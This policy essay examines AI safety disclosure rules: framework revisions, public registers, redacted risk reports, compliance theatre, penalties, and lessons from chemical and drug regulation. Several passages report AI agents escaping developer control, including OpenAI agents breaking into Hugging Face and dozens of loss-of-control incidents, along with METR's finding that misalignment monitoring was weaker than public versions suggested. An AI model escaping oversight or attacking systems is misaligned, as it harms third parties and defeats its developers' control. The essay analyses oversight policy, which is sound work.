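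The strict rate is more robust than the lenient rate. They were 67% and 53% before Zhu re-examined the disputed cases. The re-examination moved many changes from silent to partly announced, which barely affected the strict rate but cut the lenient rate to 30%. Zhu also recalculated the rates by section of the document instead of by individual commitment, which gave 49% and 20%. It's reasonably safe to conclude that companies fail to clearly identify about half to two-thirds of their material changes. The share they omit altogether is much less certain, and no comparable figures exist for other industries.

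The "silent" changes were not secret, and Zhu could find them because the old and new texts were both available. Zhu makes no claim about why companies left anything out.

### Why a justification is not enough

A company can give a true reason for a revision without telling readers exactly what changed. In its first framework, Microsoft promised a discussion every six months of how to improve the framework. In the 2026 version, it promises one at least every twelve months. Microsoft's changelog entry for this is "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which tells readers that the timing changed and why, but not that the required discussions are now half as frequent.

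California's law requires this kind of explanation. The EU code's changelog need only state "how" a framework changed, so a company could comply with an equally general line. Zhu found no sign that California's requirement had made revisions clearer. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before the law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five completed afterwards, but eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect.

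Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. Microsoft's entry could read "review of this framework: every six months before, every twelve months now (weaker)". Anyone could quickly check that against the old and new versions.

A redline, which is a copy with every edit marked, does part of this automatically. Anthropic has published one for five of its eight revisions. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes among 61 commitments. The redline marked all five, but it also marked typographical and other minor edits. The written summaries published with it left two of the five changes unclear, and nothing Anthropic published stated the direction of those two. A redline is least useful when a company rewrites most of its framework, because nearly every line is marked.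 Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0, its largest revision.

Outsiders can mark the changes themselves if they have both versions, but sometimes they don't. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework whose changelog lists new thresholds for automated AI research in June 2026 and again in July, but not whether the thresholds went up or down. The company has withdrawn the three earlier versions from its website. Companies also replaced nine files without changing the version label. Most of the differences were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta narrowed its framework this way, so that it no longer covered models that only match the frontier.

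Enforcement is weaker if nobody tracks these changes. Starting in 2028, auditors in Illinois will check whether developers comply with their own frameworks. An auditor who reads only the current text cannot notice a promise the company has deleted. Outside reviewers have a similar problem when a company edits a document they have already assessed. In May 2026, the evaluation group METR (2026) published its original review of part of an Anthropic risk report and an updated one, because it expected the company to revise the public version. It added an appendix explaining how the two differed.

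### What the public can look up

China's internet regulator publishes its algorithm register as a series of Word documents, one for each batch of approvals. Each entry lists the algorithm's name and category, the company, the product, its main purpose and the filing number. The register has no search page, so a researcher has to download the files and combine them by hand. The officials who review the security assessments and technical details do not make them public.

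Britain's register of government algorithms is much easier to use. Readers can search by organisation, function, region or stage of development, and sign up for email alerts. Each entry has a short summary and a longer description of how the tool works. Pi and colleagues counted fewer than ten entries in 2022 and roughly eighty by 2025, after registration became compulsory for central government in February 2024.

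Entries in a searchable register can stay incomplete for years. In 2022, in one of the early entries, Hampshire and Thames Valley police registered a tool for judging how likely a victim of domestic abuse is to suffer further harm. The entry describes the tool's data sources and lists 46 risk factors, far more detail than the public gets about any Chinese chatbot. It did not include an impact assessment, which the police promised to add before they put the tool into use. According to Pi and colleagues, who cite a report by Amnesty International UK, the police had neither added one nor updated the entry by 2025, although they had put the whole project on hold. A House of Lords committee had argued in 2022 that a register would need regular reviews and some penalty for missing or incomplete entries to stay reliable.

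Still, the police had promised the assessment in public, so outsiders could see that it was missing. Drug-trial registries similarly let campaigners count overdue results. If the entry were confidential, no one would follow up on the same gap unless an official remembered to ask.

The public will learn very little from New York's register. The statute, as reproduced by the New York State Senate, requires the state office to publish a list of the large developers that have filed, but not their owners or addresses. Incident reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, and California has a similar exemption. Anyone who wants to compare developers' frameworks and transparency reports has to collect them from each company's website.

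### Secrecy and outside checking

Developers have good reasons to keep some information confidential. A full account of how a company trained a model could save its competitors months of work. An incident report may describe a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed. Employees may write more frankly about a near miss, and so tell the regulator more, if they don't expect journalists and opposing lawyers to read the report.

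However, companies tend to use a right to secrecy broadly when nobody checks their claims, as American chemical companies did before 2016. As a modest safeguard, California requires developers that redact their frameworks or transparency reports to describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and to keep the full text for five years.

METR's work with Anthropic shows how much redactions can matter. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with some passages removed, assesses the dangers of its models and includes an appendix on how it monitors their use inside the company. Three METR researchers read the internal version and wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was probably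 low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The case gives some support to the argument from candour, because Anthropic wrote down unflattering examples for readers who would keep them confidential, and might not have done so in a public document. But anyone who relied on the public version would have thought too highly of the monitoring. Only the outside review corrected that impression. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but did not, and it redacted nothing. Readers would not know about a review that a company blocked, so favourable reviews may be more likely to appear.

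The effect of a redaction doesn't depend much on its length, because a single passage could change a reader's view if it described a serious failure. For its review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received a version with just five passages that the public version lacked.

Anthropic and METR worked under different terms for a larger investigation that autumn. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of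 the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

They still can't judge whether METR interpreted the missing evidence correctly. METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Reasonable experts could disagree about that, and outside experts can't fully take part in the debate without the evidence.

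Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish more of their evidence. Cotra accepts that outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should not also have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. If the evidence is public, other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies that give them access. Cotra allows for redactions to protect intellectual property, and says that METR did not release the prompts or code behind its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

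Cotra also points out that AI companies learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents, because legal and social barriers make it hard to share details privately. Anthropic redacted information on the grounds that it could help competitors build more powerful models faster. But details of how a company monitors its models could help competitors make theirs safer, and a rule that treats both kinds as trade secrets would lose that benefit.

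Secrecy is easiest to justify when a regulator can read what the public cannot and has the power to act on it. The EU's AI Office can demand a developer's technical documents. METR saw the withheld examples but could only publish an opinion about them. New York's office is entitled only to the developer's own summary of internal risks.

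## When companies file without changing what they do

A developer that writes its own risk summary can file it on time and carry on as before. Critics call this compliance theatre, which means meeting a rule's formal requirements without producing the conduct or information the rule was meant to secure. People can make this charge about almost any dull document, so it helps to know what evidence would support it.

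| Sign of theatre | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The filing is vague | Ask whether any discovery about the company could prove it false |
| Filings are interchangeable | Remove the names and see whether a reader can match filings to companies |
| The filing is unconnected to decisions | Look for a release, safeguard or budget that changed because of it |
| Filings are absent without consequence | Count the missing filings and the penalties for them |

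Outsiders can check for most of these signs, but they usually need internal records or a cooperative employee to find out whether a filing affected a decision. A short filing isn't necessarily for show. New York's registration form contains little more than names and addresses, but each is either right or wrong. A long, specific safety report may still be for show if the company set the launch date before anyone ran the tests.

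### Why paper and practice drift apart

Companies may file without changing what they do even when they aren't being dishonest. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt the procedures outsiders expect, then keep them separate from daily work to avoid disrupting it. Michael Power added in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often examine an organisation's control systems instead of the work itself, so managers learn to keep good records of those controls.

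Lauren Edelman studied American employers after Congress banned discrimination in the 1960s without specifying what employers had to do. Many created equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Judges gradually accepted these as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Employers had therefore helped decide what counted as compliance. AI developers have even more of this influence, because they write the safety frameworks that the state laws then require them to follow.

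### Europe's abandoned register of data processing

The European Union once required filings on a very large scale but later dropped the requirement. Under the 1995 Data Protection Directive, a company generally had to notify its national authority before it processed personal data by computer. The company gave its name and address, its purpose, the kinds of people and data involved, who would receive the data, and a general description of its security. Authorities put most of this in a public register.

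Britain's register covered more than 400,000 organisations in its last years. The regulator supplied standard templates for different lines of business, so one solicitor's entry could look much like any other's. The templates made filing easier, but officials could not tell from the entries which solicitors were careless with clients' files.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) ended the general duty to notify in 2018. In recital 89, the legislators explained that notification was a financial and administrative burden and "did not in all cases contribute to improving the protection of personal data". Companies now keep their own records and show them to the authority on request. They must still go to the authority when they plan processing whose high risks they cannot reduce, and when they suffer a data breach that may harm people, so the filing that remains is mainly for cases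 where an official might take action.

The recital is a judgement by legislators rather than a study, and its wording allows that notification sometimes helped. The authorities also had far more entries than any frontier AI office will receive, most of them about harmless payrolls and customer lists. Their experience is therefore stronger evidence against requiring brief filings from everyone than against requiring detailed ones from a few risky companies. Britain still makes most organisations that handle personal data register and pay a fee, largely to fund the regulator. New York's AI register will also help fund its regulator, whether or not it improves safety.

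### Silence about hiring algorithms in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 lets companies decide for themselves whether they have anything to publish. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates has had to obtain an independent audit for racial and sex bias every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. The audit's main measure for a tool that selects candidates is

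impact ratio = selection rate for a group / selection rate for the most-selected group.

If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for these documents at 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Many of the 373 employers for which they found no audit report may have had no duty to publish one, because the law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does so only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A company whose recruiters give the tool's score and the interview equal weight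 can decide that the law doesn't apply without having to tell anyone.

The compliance rate could therefore be anywhere from 4.6%, if all 391 employers used tools that the law covers, to 100%, if only those 18 did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing audit does not show that an employer broke the law. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not cover them, much as sponsors of disappointing drug trials left results unpublished.

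The city could remove much of the ambiguity by requiring employers that use such tools but consider themselves exempt to file a short explanation. Officials would then have a list of doubtful exemptions to check.

Regulators would also have to check whether companies comply. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that the city department responsible for enforcing the law had received only two complaints about hiring tools in roughly two years. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know exists. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Both teams applied the same law, so its wording cannot explain the difference.

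### California's first training-data summaries

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) is clearer about who must publish. Since January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, with a few exemptions such as systems for operating aircraft. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined how four large developers responded.

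OpenAI posted a short list of sources: public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Most of its competitors could publish the same list. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative services, from advertising to YouTube, though it did say that the data might include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail, including some on how it acquired and processed data. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that the law forced it to speak and to reveal trade secrets.

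The filings differed, and Anthropic's could probably be identified with the names removed. But Shen and colleagues concluded that none was specific enough to protect copyright or personal data, or to change how developers train their models. They attribute such failures to three gaps.

The specification gap is the difference between a law's goal and the information it requires. A novelist may want to know whether a company trained on her book, but AB 2013 requires the company to say only whether its datasets include any copyrighted material. After opponents raised concerns about trade secrets and feasibility, legislators changed the bill's requirement from "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary" and allowed general ranges in place of exact numbers.

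AB 2013 requires companies to disclose information about their training data, but accurate disclosure is hard to enforce. The law assigns no agency to enforce it. The attorney general can sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which caps civil penalties at $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue only if they lost money because of the failure to disclose, and they cannot collect penalties. Honest disclosure can cost a company more than the penalty, because admitting that it trained on copyrighted books may help an author sue. Outsiders also struggle to check the training data summaries, since a model can learn from a text without reproducing it.

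The final gap is the outcome gap, which Shen and colleagues also call an impact gap. Even an accurate disclosure changes little unless its readers can act on it. If every good model has trained on most of the internet, a customer who objects has no good alternative. Disclosure can also make conduct worse. When American law began requiring allergen labels to list sesame, some food companies added sesame to their products and declared it, because that was easier than keeping traces out.

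Food labels are a common model for AI disclosure, but their record is poor. In random samples in 1994, the FDA found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels from 1998 to 2008.

The AB 2013 evidence is early and covers only a few companies. Shen and colleagues did not measure how developers choose their data, so they cannot show that the law changed nothing. Their description of the gaps is more useful than their conclusion because it also applies to safety filings. In the formula for the share of dangerous models that filing catches, a specification gap lowers *q* (informative filings) and an enforcement gap lowers *a* (problems acted on).

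### When a penalty deters

A company that cared only about money would obey a filing rule if

p × F > G,

where p is the chance that officials detect a violation and penalise it, F is the penalty, and G is what the company gains by not complying. Most companies also care about their reputation and their staff, and many obey the law out of habit, so they may comply even when the inequality fails.

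Under the statute published by the New York State Senate, a large developer that goes a full year without registering owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 in total. That is 0.073% of the $500 million revenue threshold.

This may still be enough. Anyone can notice that a famous developer is missing from the state's public list, so p should be close to 1. G is small because the form is short and the company owes its share of the office's costs either way. A company might refuse to file in order to hide its owners or challenge the law, but few would do it to save money.

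Breaking a safety promise can be far more profitable. The maximum penalties for that are larger, but not in proportion.

| Violation | Maximum penalty | Share of $500m revenue | Share of $10bn revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, one year without registering | $365,000 | 0.073% | 0.004% |
| California, one violation of SB 53 | $1m | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| New York, first violation of the safety duties | $1m | 0.2% | 0.01% |
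| New York, each later violation | $3m | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| EU, duties on general-purpose models | 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | At least 3% | 3% |

Suppose a company promised in its framework to run a test that would delay a launch by a week and cost $5 million in profit. With a maximum penalty of $1 million, the company would make more money by skipping the test, even if it were certain that officials would find out. The EU could fine a company with $10 billion in turnover up to $300 million, so a 2% chance of the full fine would be enough to deter it.

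Even a low fine can support a register if officials collect it, whereas the FDA's high maximum fines for missing trial results do nothing because nobody expects the agency to impose them. California's privacy agency made a data broker pay $36,400 for registering late, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*. That equals 182 days at the state's rate of $200 a day. The agency also lists its decisions by date and company on its *Board decisions* page, so other brokers can see that it enforces the rule.

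Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, use a formal model to explain why companies may keep up their paperwork under weak enforcement while neglecting safety. An AI vendor in the model chooses how open to be to auditing and how much to spend on reducing harm. Customers refuse to buy below a minimum level of openness, so the vendor provides exactly that minimum. Its spending on safety depends on how likely it is that someone will find evidence against it. Leaving out the cap at zero harm, the effort it chooses is

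e = (λF / k) × (H + Δ).

Here λF is the scale of the penalty, k is how quickly the cost of safety work rises, H is the vendor's exposure to evidence from its own openness and its customers' monitoring, and Δ is its exposure to independent audits. In a worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor makes no effort. When customers find it hard to switch suppliers and there are no independent audits, the vendor reduces the chance to 37%. Easier switching lowers it to 27%, because customers have more reason to monitor a supplier they can leave. Adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. The vendor's visible compliance is the same in all three cases.

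Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers in their model for illustration, and the vendor in it cares about safety only for its effect on sales and penalties. The model is useful mainly as a warning against judging a law by how many companies file, because filing rates can be perfect while safety work varies widely.

### Alleged breaches of California's law

Outsiders have several times accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 in the law's first year. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first accusation in February, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage at that level, and that the company hadn't applied them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

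OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence. Some outside experts thought the wording was clear enough and that OpenAI had violated the framework. Whoever is right, a company that writes an ambiguous promise can later choose the reading that suits it.

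In May, OpenAI published a framework for complying with California's AI safety law. It said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and assign a tier from one to three for each. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied and pointed to evaluations under an older framework, which has no category for loss of control.

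Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December. The accusations show that specific promises are easier to enforce, since anyone can check whether a report contains four numbers, while people can argue for months about what "high risk" was supposed to trigger. Companies may respond by making fewer specific promises, or by dropping old ones without announcing it, as several did when they revised their frameworks.

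California sued OpenAI in November over the July attack in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta had subpoenaed the company at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The caption of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws and does not mention SB 53.

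Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it controlled its experiments, broke its own internal policies and gave investigators little beyond what it had already published. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singled the company out for a problem every major laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had worked constructively with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet decided the case.

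SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report most of those incidents because, like New York's law, it generally covers loss of control only if someone is hurt. A developer could therefore file everything the law requires without telling officials about dozens of escapes. In this case, officials learned the number through an investigation. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

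Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, as well as restitution and any profits from the alleged misconduct. Even the surrender of profits may not deter a company that expects to escape detection. If officials take back the gain as well as imposing a penalty, the condition becomes

p × (F + G) > G.

With the same $5 million gain and $1 million penalty as before, p would have to exceed 5/6, or 83%. But small penalties can add up if a court counts each misleading communication separately. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations.

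Private groups are also using the unfair competition law. Four nonprofits seek court orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). An order to change a testing practice could cost a developer far more than a fine.

### What even a formulaic filing can do

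Defenders of filing can reply that a dull document still puts a company on record. Like every carmaker, Volkswagen had to certify to American regulators that its diesel cars met emissions limits. The paperwork did not reveal that the cars contained software to cheat the official test. Researchers at West Virginia University measured cars on the road and found unusually high emissions, and the company eventually admitted installing the software. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to charges that included importing cars using false statements about compliance, and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

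The filings in that case were useful after the fraud came to light because they contained definite claims that prosecutors could prove false. A statement that a developer "takes safety seriously" would have been much less useful. SB 53 prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and compliance, so its filings should be usable in the same way if they are specific enough. Ziosi and colleagues also describe producing evidence for future policy as a central aim of the law, and vague filings would contribute little to that.

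Filings can also help whistleblowers. An engineer who thinks a test was too short may have nothing to report except a disagreement with a manager. If the company promised a longer test in a framework it must follow by law, the engineer can report a violation. Employees are often well placed to notice violations. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees brought 17% of them to light, compared with 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator. This is good evidence for listening to employees, but the study did not test whether filings made them more likely to speak up.

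*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed which whistleblowers it protects. The law's special protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law covers employees more broadly when they report violations of law to the government, so a binding framework with clear promises increases what they can safely report.

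The best evidence that a routine disclosure can change conduct comes from American mines. Since 2010, mining companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission have had to include their safety violations in their financial reports. These records were already public on a government website, so the requirement gave readers almost no new information. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not have to file such reports. Safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13% relative to the other mines. Labour productivity also fell slightly, which suggests the companies had made real changes.

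The comparison group makes this study much stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison. The study shows that even repetitive paperwork can matter when investors and senior managers have to look at it. But the mining companies reported violations that government inspectors had found and counted under common rules. AI developers mostly describe their own tests in their own terms, so they have far more freedom to avoid embarrassing disclosures.

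## What filing costs and whom it keeps out of the market

Even a short disclosure can cost something, as the small fall in productivity at American mines suggests. Longer filings can combine three costs. The company pays for the staff time and legal advice that go into the form. It also pays for tests that it would not otherwise have run, to produce the evidence for the filing. If it must wait for approval, it keeps paying its staff while losing the income it could have earned from the product.

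New York's registration form requires little more than paperwork. REACH, the EU's chemicals law, adds the cost of producing evidence, and drug approval adds a long wait. A registration form doesn't impose most of the costs of developing a new drug, so those costs are a weak argument against requiring one.

### How the same rule affects different companies

Suppose a start-up with $10 million in revenue and a large company with $10 billion each want to release a product. Both must complete the same form, run the same tests and wait six months for approval. During the wait, the start-up spends $400,000 a month more than it earns, and the large company misses out on $10 million a month in profit. The figures are invented.

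| Cost | Start-up | Share of its revenue | Large company | Share of its revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | $50,000 | 0.5% | $50,000 | 0.0005% |
| Producing the evidence | $1 million | 10% | $1 million | 0.01% |
| Waiting six months | $2.4 million | 24% | $60 million | 0.6% |

The form and the tests cost the same for a company of any size, so they take a thousand times larger share of the start-up's revenue. The wait costs both companies far more than the form does. The large company loses more money, but it has income from other products. If the start-up had $2 million in the bank, it would run out of money after five months, before officials decided whether to approve its product.

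### What chemical companies paid

Companies registered 2,998 substances for the second REACH deadline in 2013, at a cost of about €459 million, according to the European Commission's *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018). That averages about €153,000 per substance, or €69,000 per registrant, since companies could share the work. Costs ranged from €543 to €666,000, depending on how much data already existed and how many companies shared the cost.

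The total breaks down into €248 million for registration, €109 million for safety data sheets (which tell customers how to handle a substance) and €101 million for testing and information. Part of the registration cost pays for evidence rather than paperwork, because it includes letters of access, which companies buy for the right to use someone else's test results.

Evidence can make up a much larger share of the cost when companies have to produce it from scratch. Cefic's *Registering Low Molecular Weight Polymers* (2025) put the one-off cost of registering these polymers at over €30 billion, about 90% of it for generating data. Cefic represents the chemical industry and was arguing against the proposal, and it assumed that polymers would need much the same tests as other substances. The total is therefore best treated as a high estimate, but data would plausibly account for most of it.

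The cost of filing the same form also depends on what evidence officials accept. For substances made in quantities of 10 to 100 tonnes, the original forecast of the cost for the 2018 deadline was €581 million. Consultants who studied the law for the Commission later estimated that it could reach €1,136 million if officials accepted computer predictions and data from similar chemicals later than planned.

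Small and medium-sized companies paid 5% to 25% more than large ones to register a substance, depending on the quantity. Large companies had more practice and sometimes used software to collect information from customers. The difference is modest, but a small company has far less revenue to pay it from. Small companies also relied more on outside consultants, and 23% of them found it very difficult to hire suitable ones, compared with 13% of large companies.

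Some small Italian manufacturers sell hundreds of dyes in small volumes, and each dye may need its own EU registration. Their representatives said small companies could not afford letters of access. Before the 2018 deadline, small companies were considering selling fewer products or making less of them to avoid registration, according to Pharma Intelligence's *Never Mind IUCLID*. The EU reduced its fees for small companies and offered them online software, but neither measure covers the cost of a missing animal study.

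Most companies absorbed the cost of the 2013 registration deadline under REACH, the EU's chemicals law, and about 20% raised their prices. Before the law passed, the Commission had forecast total costs of €2.8 billion to €5.2 billion over 11 to 15 years, and health benefits of around €50 billion over 30 years. The benefit figure came from an illustrative scenario, and nobody has since measured how much of any improvement in health is due to registration. ECHA estimates that restrictions on hazardous chemicals bring health benefits of €2.1 billion a year at a cost of €0.5 billion. Those benefits come from limiting the chemicals' use, though registration provides some of the data behind the restrictions.

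### Which chemicals companies withdrew

A company has a financial reason to keep selling a product if

π × T > C,

where π is the yearly profit, T is the number of years the company expects to sell it, and C is the cost of registration. At €69,000, a chemical that earns €10,000 a year would take almost seven years to cover its registration, while one that earns €1 million would do so within a month. The chemical's danger does not appear in the formula. A high registration cost therefore drives out unprofitable chemicals, including harmless ones, and leaves profitable hazardous ones on sale unless the data lead someone to act.

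The European Commission's *Monitoring the Impacts of REACH on Innovation, Competitiveness and SMEs* (2015) provides the best evidence on withdrawals. Its consultants surveyed 1,076 companies by telephone and 566 online. About 30% of the online respondents had experienced a substance being withdrawn. Among companies that buy chemicals to use in their own work, the share was about 16%, ranging from 5% of end users to 32% of formulators, which mix chemicals into products such as paints.

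Companies dropped some substances for economic reasons, mainly specialty chemicals with small volumes and low profit margins, and others because of their hazards. Withdrawing a hazardous substance helps if customers switch to something safer, but they may switch to a less closely studied chemical. When a harmless substance is withdrawn, customers lose a product with no gain in safety. The published figures count affected companies rather than substances, so they can't show how many withdrawals were of each kind.

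Most affected companies coped by changing suppliers or reformulating their products. The European Commission's 2018 review found no evidence of major harm across the EU from substances becoming unavailable. That is reassuring about the chemical industry as a whole, but we can learn little about any companies that had closed from a survey of those still in business.

### Innovation in both directions

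In the business survey, 35% of companies said REACH had reduced their capacity to innovate, and 11% said it had increased it. Nearly a third had moved research staff to compliance work. About half said it had no effect on how quickly they could bring products to market, while almost 20% reported a delay of up to six months and 15% reported a longer one.

But 23% of companies had launched new products or services using knowledge they gained from complying, and more than half of those that lost access to a substance did research to find a replacement. About a quarter of the companies in the telephone survey reported more research activity, though only 10% in the online survey had increased their research budgets. Some of the extra research probably went into replacing products that customers were already happy with. A safer replacement can still be worthwhile even if it doesn't increase the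 company's sales.

ECHA saw no sign that REACH had reduced the flow of new substances, with companies registering about 195 a year. It warned that the figures were hard to compare with earlier ones, partly because the old law used different quantity thresholds. The old law required companies to notify new chemicals from 10 kilograms a year, but exempted most older ones. REACH raised the threshold for new chemicals to a tonne a year and made companies register the older ones too. A filing duty can help newcomers if it replaces rules that favoured established products.

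REACH also lets companies research a substance before fully registering it. Large companies make good use of this exemption, but small and medium-sized ones submit only about 16% of the notifications, and nearly a third of those surveyed had not heard of it.

### When drugs needed proof that they worked

American drug regulation is a much stronger example of rules keeping products and companies out of the market. From 1938, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, and the FDA had 180 days to reject it. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects in Europe, Congress removed the time limit and also required proof that drugs worked, usually from controlled trials.

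In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published a well-known assessment of the 1962 law. As *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry* (Danzon and Keuffel, 2014) explains, he compared how quickly new drugs won market share from older ones before and after the law. If the law had made new drugs more effective, those launched after 1962 should have won share faster. He found little sign of this and concluded that the benefits were minimal. The cost was the value patients would have gained from drugs that companies no longer launched, and he estimated that it far exceeded the benefits.

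The number of new drugs fell. The table combines Danzon and Keuffel's account with figures from Grabowski and Vernon's *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977).

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Companies that launched at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Four largest companies' share of sales of new drugs | 24% | 25% | 49% |
| Four largest companies' share of all drug sales | 27% | 24% | 26% |

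Critics, including the economist Peter Temin, questioned how Peltzman had measured the costs and benefits. Market share is an imperfect measure of effectiveness, because doctors may prescribe a heavily advertised drug that works no better than its rivals. Peltzman also attributed the whole decline in new drugs to the law, although scientists may already have made the easiest discoveries and thalidomide may have made doctors and companies more cautious. Patients also lost little from the absence of any drugs that didn't work.

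Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas addressed part of this criticism by comparing the United States with Britain, which did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. A shortage of new discoveries should have affected both countries. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell sixfold in America and threefold in Britain. They estimated that regulation had roughly doubled the cost of each new American drug. The estimate may be too low, because British companies also wanted to sell in America and had to plan for its rules.

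The comparison is good evidence that the 1962 law reduced the number of new drugs, though it doesn't show that patients were worse off overall. The evidence that the law favoured large companies is weaker. When there are fewer new drugs, fewer companies will launch one, even if the rules treat all companies alike. The four largest companies' share of new drug sales is better evidence because it almost doubled while their share of all sales barely changed. But the increase came only in the last period, when a few successful products could have caused much of it.

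Filing alone probably explains little of the decline in new drugs. Companies had been submitting safety evidence since 1938, and reviews took about seven months on average. In the late 1950s, companies were still launching a record number of new drugs, more than 50 a year. The large decline came after Congress demanded proof of effectiveness and let reviews run without a deadline.

Time became one of the largest costs of developing a drug. The average time between a drug's first patent application and its approval rose from 3.5 years in the 1950s to 14 years in the mid-1980s. Roughly half of the estimated $802 million cost per drug in the 1990s was the return that investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. Danzon and Keuffel cite a study estimating that shortening every phase of clinical trials by 25% would save $129 million per drug.

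Regulators can also reduce delays by hiring more reviewers. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees that help fund its reviews. The median approval time for priority drugs fell from 14.9 months in 1993 to 6.7 months in 2003. Before the change, review times varied with the applicant's characteristics, but one study found no such pattern afterward. Drugs that the FDA reviewed faster also had more reports of serious side effects, although the researcher behind that study estimated that the benefit to patients of earlier access far outweighed the added harm.

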